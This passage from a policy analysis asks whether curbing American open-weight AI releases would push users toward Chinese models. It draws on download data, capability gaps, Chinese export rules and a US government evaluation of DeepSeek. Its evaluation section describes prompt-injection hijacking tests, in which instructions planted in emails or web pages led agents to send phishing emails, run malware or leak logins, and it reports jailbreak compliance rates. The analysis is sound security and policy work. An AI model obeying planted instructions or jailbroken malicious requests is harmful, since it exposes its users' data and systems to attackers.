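Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric compares a model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. They use the tenth-ranked model instead of an average because one very popular release can distort an average. Among models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, for example, such a release can raise the mean to about ten times the median.

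gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads 180 days after release. Its score of 20.3 implies that the tenth-ranked model in its class had about 1.06 million at the same age. The table compares gpt-oss-120b with three other models of similar size.

| Model | Developer's country | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 19.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
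| Nemotron 3 Super | US | 17.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | – | – |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 4.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – |

Both American models did much better than their Chinese competitors, and gpt-oss-120b kept its lead for months, which curiosity at launch wouldn't explain. But their scores are high partly because few models of this size are popular. After 60 days, gpt-oss-120b had 6.5 million downloads and a score of 13.7. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B had almost as many downloads, 6.3 million, but scored only 4.1 because more models of its size are popular.

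The smaller gpt-oss model succeeded against stronger competition. By May 2026, gpt-oss-20b had 68.3 million downloads, more than any other model with 10 to 50 billion parameters. The runner-up, a Qwen2.5 model released almost a year earlier, had 37.6 million. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an earlier analysis of the same data, called gpt-oss the only new entrant from late 2025 that showed signs of affecting the balance of downloads between countries.

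**New users or Chinese models' users?**

China's lead in cumulative downloads nevertheless kept growing, from 23 million when gpt-oss came out to 428 million by March 2026. Qwen's monthly downloads also kept growing, rising by three-quarters between December and February, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5.

gpt-oss may still have taken users from Chinese models, but it was too small to change the totals much. OpenAI's open models had about 79 million downloads by March 2026. Chinese models received 62% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked in the year to that month. If all gpt-oss downloads had gone to Chinese models instead, China's share would have been about 67%. A five-point difference would be hard to notice in a market that grew sixfold in a year.

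Paying customers seem to have moved to the new American models less than downloads suggest. In Menlo Ventures' survey, Chinese models received 89% of spending on open models and Llama received 7%, which leaves at most 4% for gpt-oss, Nemotron, Gemma and Mistral together. Self-hosted copies aside, there is no sign in the survey that the new American models won back many business customers from Kimi or DeepSeek.

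Lambert and Brand's daily download records could provide a better answer. The records cover all public models and start in early July 2025, about a month before gpt-oss came out. If gpt-oss took users from Qwen, downloads of Qwen models with 14 to 32 billion parameters should have fallen in August relative to downloads of Qwen's smallest models, which gpt-oss was too large to replace. The same comparison for Nemotron 3 Super could draw on much more data from before its release.

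Of the four cases, this one involves the products most like those a restriction would remove. But adding a model and taking one away don't have exactly opposite effects. Someone who has spent months building on gpt-oss has more to lose than someone who tried it in its first week, and may keep using the old weights instead of switching to another model.

### What the cases suggest about the diversion share

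None of the four cases yields a diversion share directly. When economists studying a merger lack data on switching, they often assume that customers who lose a product will divide themselves among the remaining ones in proportion to those products' popularity. Lambert and Brand's lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class make this calculation possible for gpt-oss:

| Model lost | Chinese share of the other nine models' downloads | Counting only models released since 2025 |
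|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 65% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 100% |

The first column includes popular older models from Mistral and Meta, which have had years to accumulate downloads. The second is a better guide for someone who wants a recent model. Its 100% figure excludes Nemotron 3 Super because that model is not on the list. Adding the first 60 days of downloads for Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3.5-122B lowers the figure to about 81%. A restriction couldn't remove existing copies of Nemotron 3 Super, but it could prevent a successor.

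These percentages are probably too high, partly because some people chose gpt-oss over Qwen for its American origin. The calculation also assumes that everyone stays with open weights, but the Fable 5 case suggests that customers who only need a service will use another American service. If 30% of gpt-oss users moved to closed services or gave up, the share diverted to Chinese models would be 34% to 46% using the first column, and about 57% using the second with Nemotron 3 Super included.

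People will also pay to avoid the trouble of switching. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a mid-2025 study of OpenRouter in which closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well. Taboga attributes the premium to reliability, integration with other software and the cost of switching. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American companies had only 23% of the traffic, but they processed nearly three times as many tokens as in January. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that overall demand responded little to price but that hobbyists were very sensitive to it. Hobbyists who lost a free American model would therefore be more likely than large companies to choose a free Chinese one.

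The evidence is consistent with roughly half of the users of American open-weight models switching to Chinese ones if the American models were restricted. The share would probably be higher among those who must run a recent model themselves, and well below half among those who could use a closed service. It would start low, because existing weights would keep working, and rise over time. After two or three years without new American releases, most users who still needed open weights would have few recent options other than Chinese models and Mistral's.

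A share of one-half makes substitution a serious objection to a broad ban. But in the earlier worked example, which used the same share, the restriction would backfire only if Chinese models were at least about one and a half times as harmful per user.

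## What users could turn to instead

The estimate that roughly half of displaced users would move to Chinese models averages over users with very different options. A software company that buys tokens from a host can switch to almost any model. A laboratory that studies how models work internally needs the weights, and few places offer recent ones.

### American weights already in circulation

Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. Two days later, Ergo was the best American open-weight model on the index Raschka used, with 323 points, a level Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached in June. If Congress banned new releases, anyone could still use Ergo, which scores about as well as Fable 5 did when the Commerce Department restricted that model's export.

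Ergo would quickly fall further behind, though. The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368 on December 3, up to 45 points more than Fable 5 in June. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. If Chinese open-weight models improved by 45 points every six months, their lead over Ergo would grow from 14 points to about 100 in a year.

Old weights stay useful longer for some jobs than for others. Summarising support calls doesn't get harder from year to year, which may be part of the reason Llama 3.1 was still so popular almost two years after its release. Defending software gets harder because attackers' models keep improving, so a security team would probably give up on old weights sooner than a call centre would.

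Other developers can also improve weights that have already been released. A ban on American releases wouldn't stop a company in Seoul from training Ergo further and publishing the result. Some American developers release more than weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that Nvidia releases much of the data behind Nemotron, and that the research institute Ai2 publishes the weights, data and code of its OLMo models. A foreign lab could use these materials to build successors if it could pay for the computing.

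### Closed American services

After a restriction, many developers who use open models could send more work to closed models they already use. In a 2026 survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 50% used both kinds, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones, so about 63% of those who used open models also used a closed one. The survey doesn't separate American open models from Chinese ones, however. A developer who uses a closed model to write code may also still be unable to send it patient records.

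Price is less of an obstacle to choosing a closed American model than the reputation of Chinese models suggests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing office at the US standards agency NIST, looked for an American model about as capable as China's DeepSeek V4 Pro at a price per token that wasn't much higher. It found only one, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 mini (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven tests CAISI used to compare costs, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

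Closed services also meet some of the needs that lead people to self-host. According to Mozilla, providers of closed models typically offer security certification, compliance with the American health privacy law HIPAA, and a promise not to keep customers' data. That might be enough for a hospital that self-hosts only for privacy. The hassle of self-hosting also pushes users toward closed services. In the survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames on poor tools rather than the models' ability.

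Closed services are no use to people who must work offline or want to change the weights. Foreign governments have also had a reason to distrust these services since June, when a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

### Mistral and other models from outside China

Mistral is the obvious choice for anyone who wants neither an American closed model nor a Chinese open one, but it is much less prominent than it was. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models, prepared for an October 2026 lecture, includes two from Mistral, both from 2023. Every model on it after gpt-oss in August 2025 is Chinese. The timeline is one researcher's selection, but it fits the fall in Mistral's share of new derivatives.

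Mistral still publishes open-weight models, including the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3, which it released in December 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Smaller efforts include a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. A university or a ministry might well prefer that model to a stronger one whose developer keeps the training data private.

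A restriction could make these alternatives better. Some companies chose gpt-oss or Nemotron because a customer or regulator forbids Chinese software. For those that have to self-host, Mistral would be one of the few suppliers left. It could spend the extra revenue on stronger models, but that would take years, and Mistral would be a weak substitute for a company that needs a recent large model now.

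### How size and the threshold change the answer

Comparisons between countries usually involve each one's largest model, which most people can't run. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model of any size scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis' main index. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Someone with one chip has therefore already given up much more capability than they would probably lose by switching from an American model to a Chinese one of the same size.

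Restricting only the strongest models would hardly affect these users, since Google and OpenAI could keep releasing small ones. A broad ban would affect them, but gradually.

| User | Broad ban on American releases | Limit on the strongest models only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a small model on one chip | old gpt-oss or Gemma, later Qwen or Mistral | new small American models |
| Runs a large model on its own servers | Ergo at first, then Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek | a weaker American model, or Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek |
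| Buys answers from a host | closed American services or hosted Chinese models | the same |

A capability threshold would displace far fewer people than a ban, but a larger share of those who need their own copy might choose Chinese weights. The strongest open models are very large, so the organisations that run them on their own hardware tend to have plenty of money and skilled engineers, and would find it fairly easy to switch. Many other users get these models through a host and could move to a closed service instead.

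Smaller models keep gaining abilities that only large ones used to have, so a threshold that covers only Ergo today would in time cover models that run on one server, and eventually on one chip. The regulator would also have to keep raising the threshold. Otherwise, a rule aimed at a handful of developers would gradually become close to a ban.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Chinese open models are the main alternative for anyone who needs recent weights. If they are much weaker than the American models, fewer users would switch to them, and they would also be less useful to attackers.

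CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most careful public measurement. It covered nine tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI then combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability, *θ*, and the task's difficulty, *δ*:

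*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model trailed the frontier (the best models released so far) by about eight months.

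The gap varied widely by task. In one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. They scored 32% and 71% on a set of difficult hacking challenges, and 44% and 78% on PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the average understates how much weaker DeepSeek's model was.

DeepSeek's own tests showed a much smaller gap of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included private ones that a developer couldn't have trained its model to pass. Estimates based on public tests may therefore overrate Chinese models, or any model whose developer cares about rankings.

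Later estimates are mostly shorter:

| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | best open and closed models, in cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | open and closed models, by length of task | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models | 93 days |
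| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo and the best closed models | 177 days |

The estimates used different tests and different models, so they don't prove that the gap halved in seven months. The research group Epoch AI, which Mozilla also cites, puts the average gap at four months. Raschka's figures also depend on the day the gap is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4 and 93 days behind 29 days later, though the model hadn't changed. At release, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130, so there is no sign that Chinese open models are falling further behind.

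The newer models are also good enough for much paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. It also reports that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Through a host like this, customers can use a Chinese model without owning the hardware or sending data to China.

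**The right comparison**

Nearly all of these estimates compare Chinese models with the best closed ones. That is useful for judging who leads in AI, but it's the wrong comparison for judging a restriction on open releases. Such a restriction would leave GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.2 on sale but take away successors to Ergo and gpt-oss. Fable 5.2's weights were never available to the people who need weights.

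The best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 14 points higher than Ergo and was about three months ahead. A company that lost access to Ergo would probably be happy to switch, and an attacker who lost access would be no worse off. So for the strongest models, supporters of restrictions can't currently count on the substitute being less capable.

Users could be left without an equally good Chinese alternative if the restriction stopped an unusually strong American release. If an American company had been about to publish the weights of a model as good as Fable 5.2, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 31 points weaker, and people who wanted weights of that quality would have had to wait some months for a Chinese model to catch up. Such a release is plausible, because Meta has published a version of its Muse Spark model as Muse Spark Open.

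The comparison between Kimi and Ergo is also little help in judging small models. That would require comparing Google's latest Gemma with a Qwen model of the same size.

### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

The argument that users would switch to Chinese models depends on Chinese companies continuing to give them away, which began to look less certain in July 2026. Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Two of the three anonymous sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. The limits might apply only to future models, and nobody had decided whether or when to introduce them.

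The rules might resemble a proposal that Chinese legal experts made at a roundtable in May, according to Reuters. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to notify the government, more advanced tools would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China. Chinese officials were worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to Chinese software, so they had much the same reasons for caution as American officials.

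Ten days after the story, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness." Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagreed with observers who thought this settled the matter, because Xi had also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Chinese leaders often insist on both development and security, and Webster thought they had not yet decided how to balance the two.

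**The October draft**

On October 16, the Chinese government published a proposal that would ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The restrictions would cover a large model if its developer used more than about 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train it, if it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The Biden administration used the same computing threshold in its January 2025 rule. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold.

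Two exceptions would largely spare open-weight models from Beijing's proposed AI export rules. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rules wouldn't apply to technology that is already public, and that open-source releases would get a simplified licence, which *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes as automatic. The Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, concluded that the rules would have no real effect on the published versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

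The exception for public technology doesn't cover unpublished models. A developer would need the licence before publishing, and even if the government issued licences automatically at first, it could later start refusing them. The proposal would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict models of any size trained on "important data."

So far the registration process hasn't stopped anyone. Companies had to start registering some technology transfers on the day the draft came out. On October 22 a social media account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could publish their models (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked for comment.

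Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro was a better test. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company put the weights on Hugging Face in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "3T-class," meaning it has around 3 trillion parameters, well above the proposed limit. If the government had wanted to keep China's best open model at home, this release was the obvious one to stop. The public consultation closed on November 15, and the final rules could still be stricter.

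**The companies' own decisions**

Companies may stop publishing model weights for commercial reasons before any government forces them to. In mid-November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed, but 荣 mentions a published version of Qwen3.8-Max, so its policy seems to vary by model. Closing the flagship doesn't affect Alibaba's small models, which account for most Qwen downloads.

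Other developers still publish their best models but ask large customers for more. Lambert lists several new conditions:

- Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue.
- MiniMax M3 has a similar limit of $20 million a year.
- GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion.

Most startups will never reach these limits, and Meta set the same $20 million limit for Muse Spark Open, so they aren't a reason to prefer American weights. The limits matter more to the hosting companies through which many people use Kimi. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 have the MIT licence, which has no such conditions. Chinese models may not stay as cheap. Mozilla reports that in August DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old one. But other hosts can run the same weights and charge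 less.

Chinese companies have kept releasing models. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, though it delayed GLM-5.3's weights. DeepSeek followed V4 Pro with V4.1-Flash, and Moonshot published two flagship models in about four months. A user who lost an American model today could easily find a recent Chinese one. If the Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, their existing ones would remain available but would become outdated, just as Ergo would, so the case for restricting American releases would get stronger over a year or two.

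### American measures against Chinese models

Washington could try to restrict American releases and block access to Chinese models at the same time. The measures under discussion vary a lot in how much effect they would have.

A procurement ban, such as the one the House committee chairmen recommended in November, would stop federal contractors from using Chinese models in government work. They would have to choose between closed American services, old American weights and Mistral. A company with no government customers could ignore the ban, unless its clients also started asking it not to use Chinese models.

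Adding a Chinese AI developer to the Commerce Department's Entity List wouldn't stop Americans from downloading its models. The list requires a licence to export American technology to the companies on it, so the developer would find it harder to buy American chips. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, when it was still called Zhipu, and its models have become much more popular since then. In June 2026 the department held off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government centre.

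A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill might persuade some cautious buyers, but the companies that adopted Kimi or Qwen mostly did so because they thought the models were better or cheaper, and a warning wouldn't change that. It would also make little sense for the government to promote American open models while restricting their release.

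Only a ban on hosting and using Chinese models would come close to blocking substitution inside the United States. Most businesses would obey it. The government could use its legal power over download platforms and cloud companies, and could also forbid American hosts to sign the licence agreements that Moonshot now requires. Displaced American companies would mostly move to closed services or keep using old weights. The ban would cause the harm that the startup founders warned about in July, and no new American open models would be coming to replace the Chinese ones.

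Developers abroad could still download Kimi from ModelScope, Alibaba's model library. China's draft rules also leave online access to Chinese models unrestricted. Many foreign customers now use Chinese models through American hosts. If the US government barred those hosts from offering the models, some customers would probably switch to servers in China, where the Chinese authorities could access their data.

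## The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

If about half of displaced users moved to Chinese models, those models would have to be considerably more harmful than the ones they replaced for total harm to rise. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published on September 30, 2025, seems to show that they are. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to obey instructions that an attacker had planted. Under a common jailbreak, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

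But to assess a limit on open releases, DeepSeek's models should be compared with American open-weight models, not closed ones like GPT-5. The evaluation therefore supports the argument only to the extent that DeepSeek's models did worse than OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI also tested.

### What CAISI tested

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI also looks for security flaws and foreign influence in "adversaries' AI systems," acts as the AI industry's main contact in the government, and helps advance American leadership in AI. It was therefore evaluating a competitor of the companies it works with, which is a good reason to check its methods but not to assume its numbers are wrong.

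The three DeepSeek models were R1, from January 2025; R1-0528, an update from May; and V3.1, which came out in August and was the most capable of the three. Three of the four American models were closed: OpenAI's GPT-5, its smaller and cheaper GPT-5-mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The fourth, gpt-oss, had weights that anyone could download.

CAISI tested these models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and political content. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

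CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on machines it controlled, not through DeepSeek's online service. It presumably reached GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public, through a hosted service, as it did with closed models in later evaluations. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes all the models as locally run, but that is very unlikely to be true of the two closed models.

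### How the attacks worked

CAISI had explained how it tests AI agents for hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. Each scenario gives an agent a legitimate task in a simulated workplace, with a harmful instruction planted in an email, file or web page that the agent reads while doing the task.

The January tests used AgentDojo, a free set of scenarios from researchers at ETH Zurich. CAISI added more serious attacks, such as telling the agent to run a program from an untrusted web address, or to email a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. In the DeepSeek evaluation's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

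A twelvefold difference under one set of attacks could be much smaller under stronger ones, since no success rate can exceed 100%. In the January tests, the strongest existing attack on an Anthropic model worked 11% of the time. After CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. In another January test, the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% to 80% when attackers could try 25 times. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers in a later public competition succeeded at least once in hijacking each of the 13 leading models they targeted.

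For the jailbreak test, CAISI combined a well-known jailbreak with openly malicious requests in areas such as harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime, and counted how often each model complied. Responses to such requests are easier to score, because a neutral question about a software flaw might come from someone trying to fix it. But a careful attacker would hide his purpose, and the test didn't measure how the models respond to disguised requests.

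A compliance rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers are, so CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured how much relevant detail each answer contained as well.

### The headline results

CAISI compared DeepSeek with different American models for different results:

| Result | DeepSeek model | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions | R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
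| Complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, against 8% | R1-0528 | "U.S. reference models", apparently including gpt-oss |
| Repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives | DeepSeek's models | "U.S. reference models" |
| Solved fewer software and hacking tasks | V3.1 | the best American model on each test |
| Cost more for similar performance | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini |

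The security figures are for R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, and the company's other models did worse. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts in one set of tests, while the leading American model sent none. Someone replacing an American model would probably have picked V3.1, because it was newer and more capable, so the R1-0528 figures may understate the risk.

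The best American model solved between 20% and 80% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. The gap was much smaller on general knowledge and question answering.

CAISI tested political content with 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives in both English and Chinese. This finding is relevant to Brooks and Fang's worry about dependence, but not to misuse or hijacking. How often Chinese models repeat these narratives also varies by model and language. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

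GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results on the 13 performance benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

### DeepSeek against gpt-oss

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis called the larger version the most intelligent American open-weight model (quoted in Willison, 2025). It was therefore the best American open-weight model CAISI could have chosen, though not an exact match for DeepSeek's models. It ranked below R1-0528 but was much smaller.

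**Capability**

In December 2025, CAISI published gpt-oss's scores beside those of the other models. These are the percentages of tasks each model solved:

| Test | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
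| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight tests, but gpt-oss beat V3.1 only on the two hacking tests. On average, GPT-5 solved 81% of the tasks, V3.1 68% and gpt-oss 65%. A company that lost access to gpt-oss could therefore have found V3.1 slightly better, at least for work other than hacking. This supports the first half of the argument, that users would switch.

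**Hijacking**

The twelvefold gap is between R1-0528 and two closed models. In the report's overview of its security tests, CAISI wrote that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded the robustness of all DeepSeek models." So gpt-oss was at least as hard to hijack as R1-0528, but its advantage could be anywhere from zero to very large.

The size of that advantage decides whether a restriction would make hijacking more common. Take the invented shares used earlier for companies, with 40% moving to Chinese models, 20% keeping older American weights and 40% moving to closed services. Set the hijacking risk of the closed models at 1 and that of R1-0528 at 12, and call gpt-oss's risk *g*. If the older weights are as risky as gpt-oss, the restriction increases hijacking only if:

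0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × *g* + 0.4 × 1 > *g*

This is true when *g* is below 6.5. If gpt-oss were three times as easy to hijack as GPT-5 and Opus 4, for example, the restriction would make hijacking more common. If it were nine times as easy, hijacking would become less common, because the companies moving to closed services would gain more security than the companies moving to DeepSeek would lose.

For a hospital that must self-host, moving from gpt-oss to R1-0528 would increase the risk unless the two models were equally easy to hijack.

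The twelvefold figure applies much better to a company's decision to leave GPT-5 for DeepSeek to save money, because that company takes on the whole difference in risk, at least under CAISI's attacks. Many American companies have made that kind of move, but not because of any restriction on open weights.

**Jailbreaking**

The jailbreak results support the argument more strongly. According to CAISI's overview, DeepSeek's models complied with most malicious requests under a well-known jailbreak, while the American models, including the open-weight gpt-oss, did not. R1-0528 complied with 94%. If gpt-oss complied with fewer than half, R1-0528's rate was at least 1.9 times as high. TechRepublic gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models. If that includes gpt-oss, R1-0528 complied about eight times as often, or more. TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek, 95% to 100%, doesn't quite match CAISI's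 94%, so it may describe particular kinds of request.

In the first worked example, where half of all users moved to Chinese models, a restriction backfired if those models were more than 1.48 times as harmful. R1-0528 was weaker at hacking than gpt-oss, solving 72% as many tasks on Cybench and 85% as many on CVE-Bench. If those scores roughly measure how useful its help would be to a hacker, the eightfold difference in compliance would make R1-0528 about six times as harmful as gpt-oss, well above the 1.48 threshold.

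But this holds only for people who try one well-known jailbreak and give up. Cisco's *How Safe Are GPT-OSS-Safeguard Models* reports that single-prompt attacks on the larger gpt-oss model succeeded 7% of the time, close to CAISI's average for American models. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 61% of the time. A model that complied with every request would comply only 1.64 times as often as gpt-oss did under those longer attacks.

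Adjusting for R1-0528's weaker hacking ability lowers the ratio to between 1.2 and 1.4, which is below the break-even point. The ratio might stay above that point in biology, because R1-0528 did better than gpt-oss on GPQA, which includes graduate-level biology questions. Someone who can remove a downloaded model's refusals altogether doesn't need a jailbreak for either model.

The jailbreak gap therefore matters most for casual misuse by people who use whatever model is at hand.

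**Cost**

The 35% saving doesn't apply to gpt-oss either, but American open-weight models may also have been cheaper than DeepSeek's. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* (2026) gives April 2026 prices for hosted versions of V3.1 and the larger gpt-oss model. V3.1 cost $0.27 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens, while gpt-oss cost $0.09 and $0.45. At three input tokens per output token, V3.1 cost about 2.5 times as much. These prices are per token, so the difference in cost per finished task may not be the same.

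### Criticisms of the evaluation

**Political framing**

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) quotes a post in which he added that letting adversaries control AI threatens American security.

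The most detailed criticism of the report is *The Demonization of DeepSeek* by Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their refusals removed. He calls the report a "political hit piece" meant to protect American companies, and points out that CAISI found no spyware or hidden backdoors in DeepSeek's weights. That is an important correction for anyone who thought it had, but NIST's announcement doesn't allege either. The security results concern how the models respond to attacks, and a model with no malicious code can still follow instructions in a malicious email.

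Lutnick's summary goes further than the evidence. It fits GPT-5's scores but not gpt-oss's, since DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests CAISI later published. CAISI's researchers were more careful than Lutnick and, according to Daily Security Review, called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested.

**Choice of models**

Hartford also complains that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models. CAISI did include gpt-oss, which he elsewhere calls "hilariously easy to jailbreak," but not Llama or Mistral. He thinks testing those would have shown that open models in general have fewer safeguards than closed ones. If so, part of the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5 exists because DeepSeek is open, not because it is Chinese.

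Llama's absence from the evaluation also matters because many displaced users would keep running old American models, so the effect of a restriction depends partly on how well Llama 3.1 resists attack. Hartford suggests testing older American models too, though his example is GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never published.

The closed models also came from only two American companies, so the results don't show that American models in general are safer. Hansen (2025), in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, notes that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language.

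CAISI didn't test V3.2, which DeepSeek released the same week. This was probably unavoidable because evaluations take time, but it made the cost comparison outdated almost immediately. Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* reports the objection that DeepSeek had cut prices by more than half for its newer models.

**Where the models ran**

Hartford distinguishes three ways to use DeepSeek: through its own service, which sends data to China; through another company's servers; and on one's own computer. He accuses NIST of deliberately blurring them by counting local downloads while warning about national security. He is right that self-hosting keeps a user's prompts away from DeepSeek, but it doesn't prevent hijacking. An agent on a company's own server can still read a malicious email and send the company's passwords to whoever wrote it.

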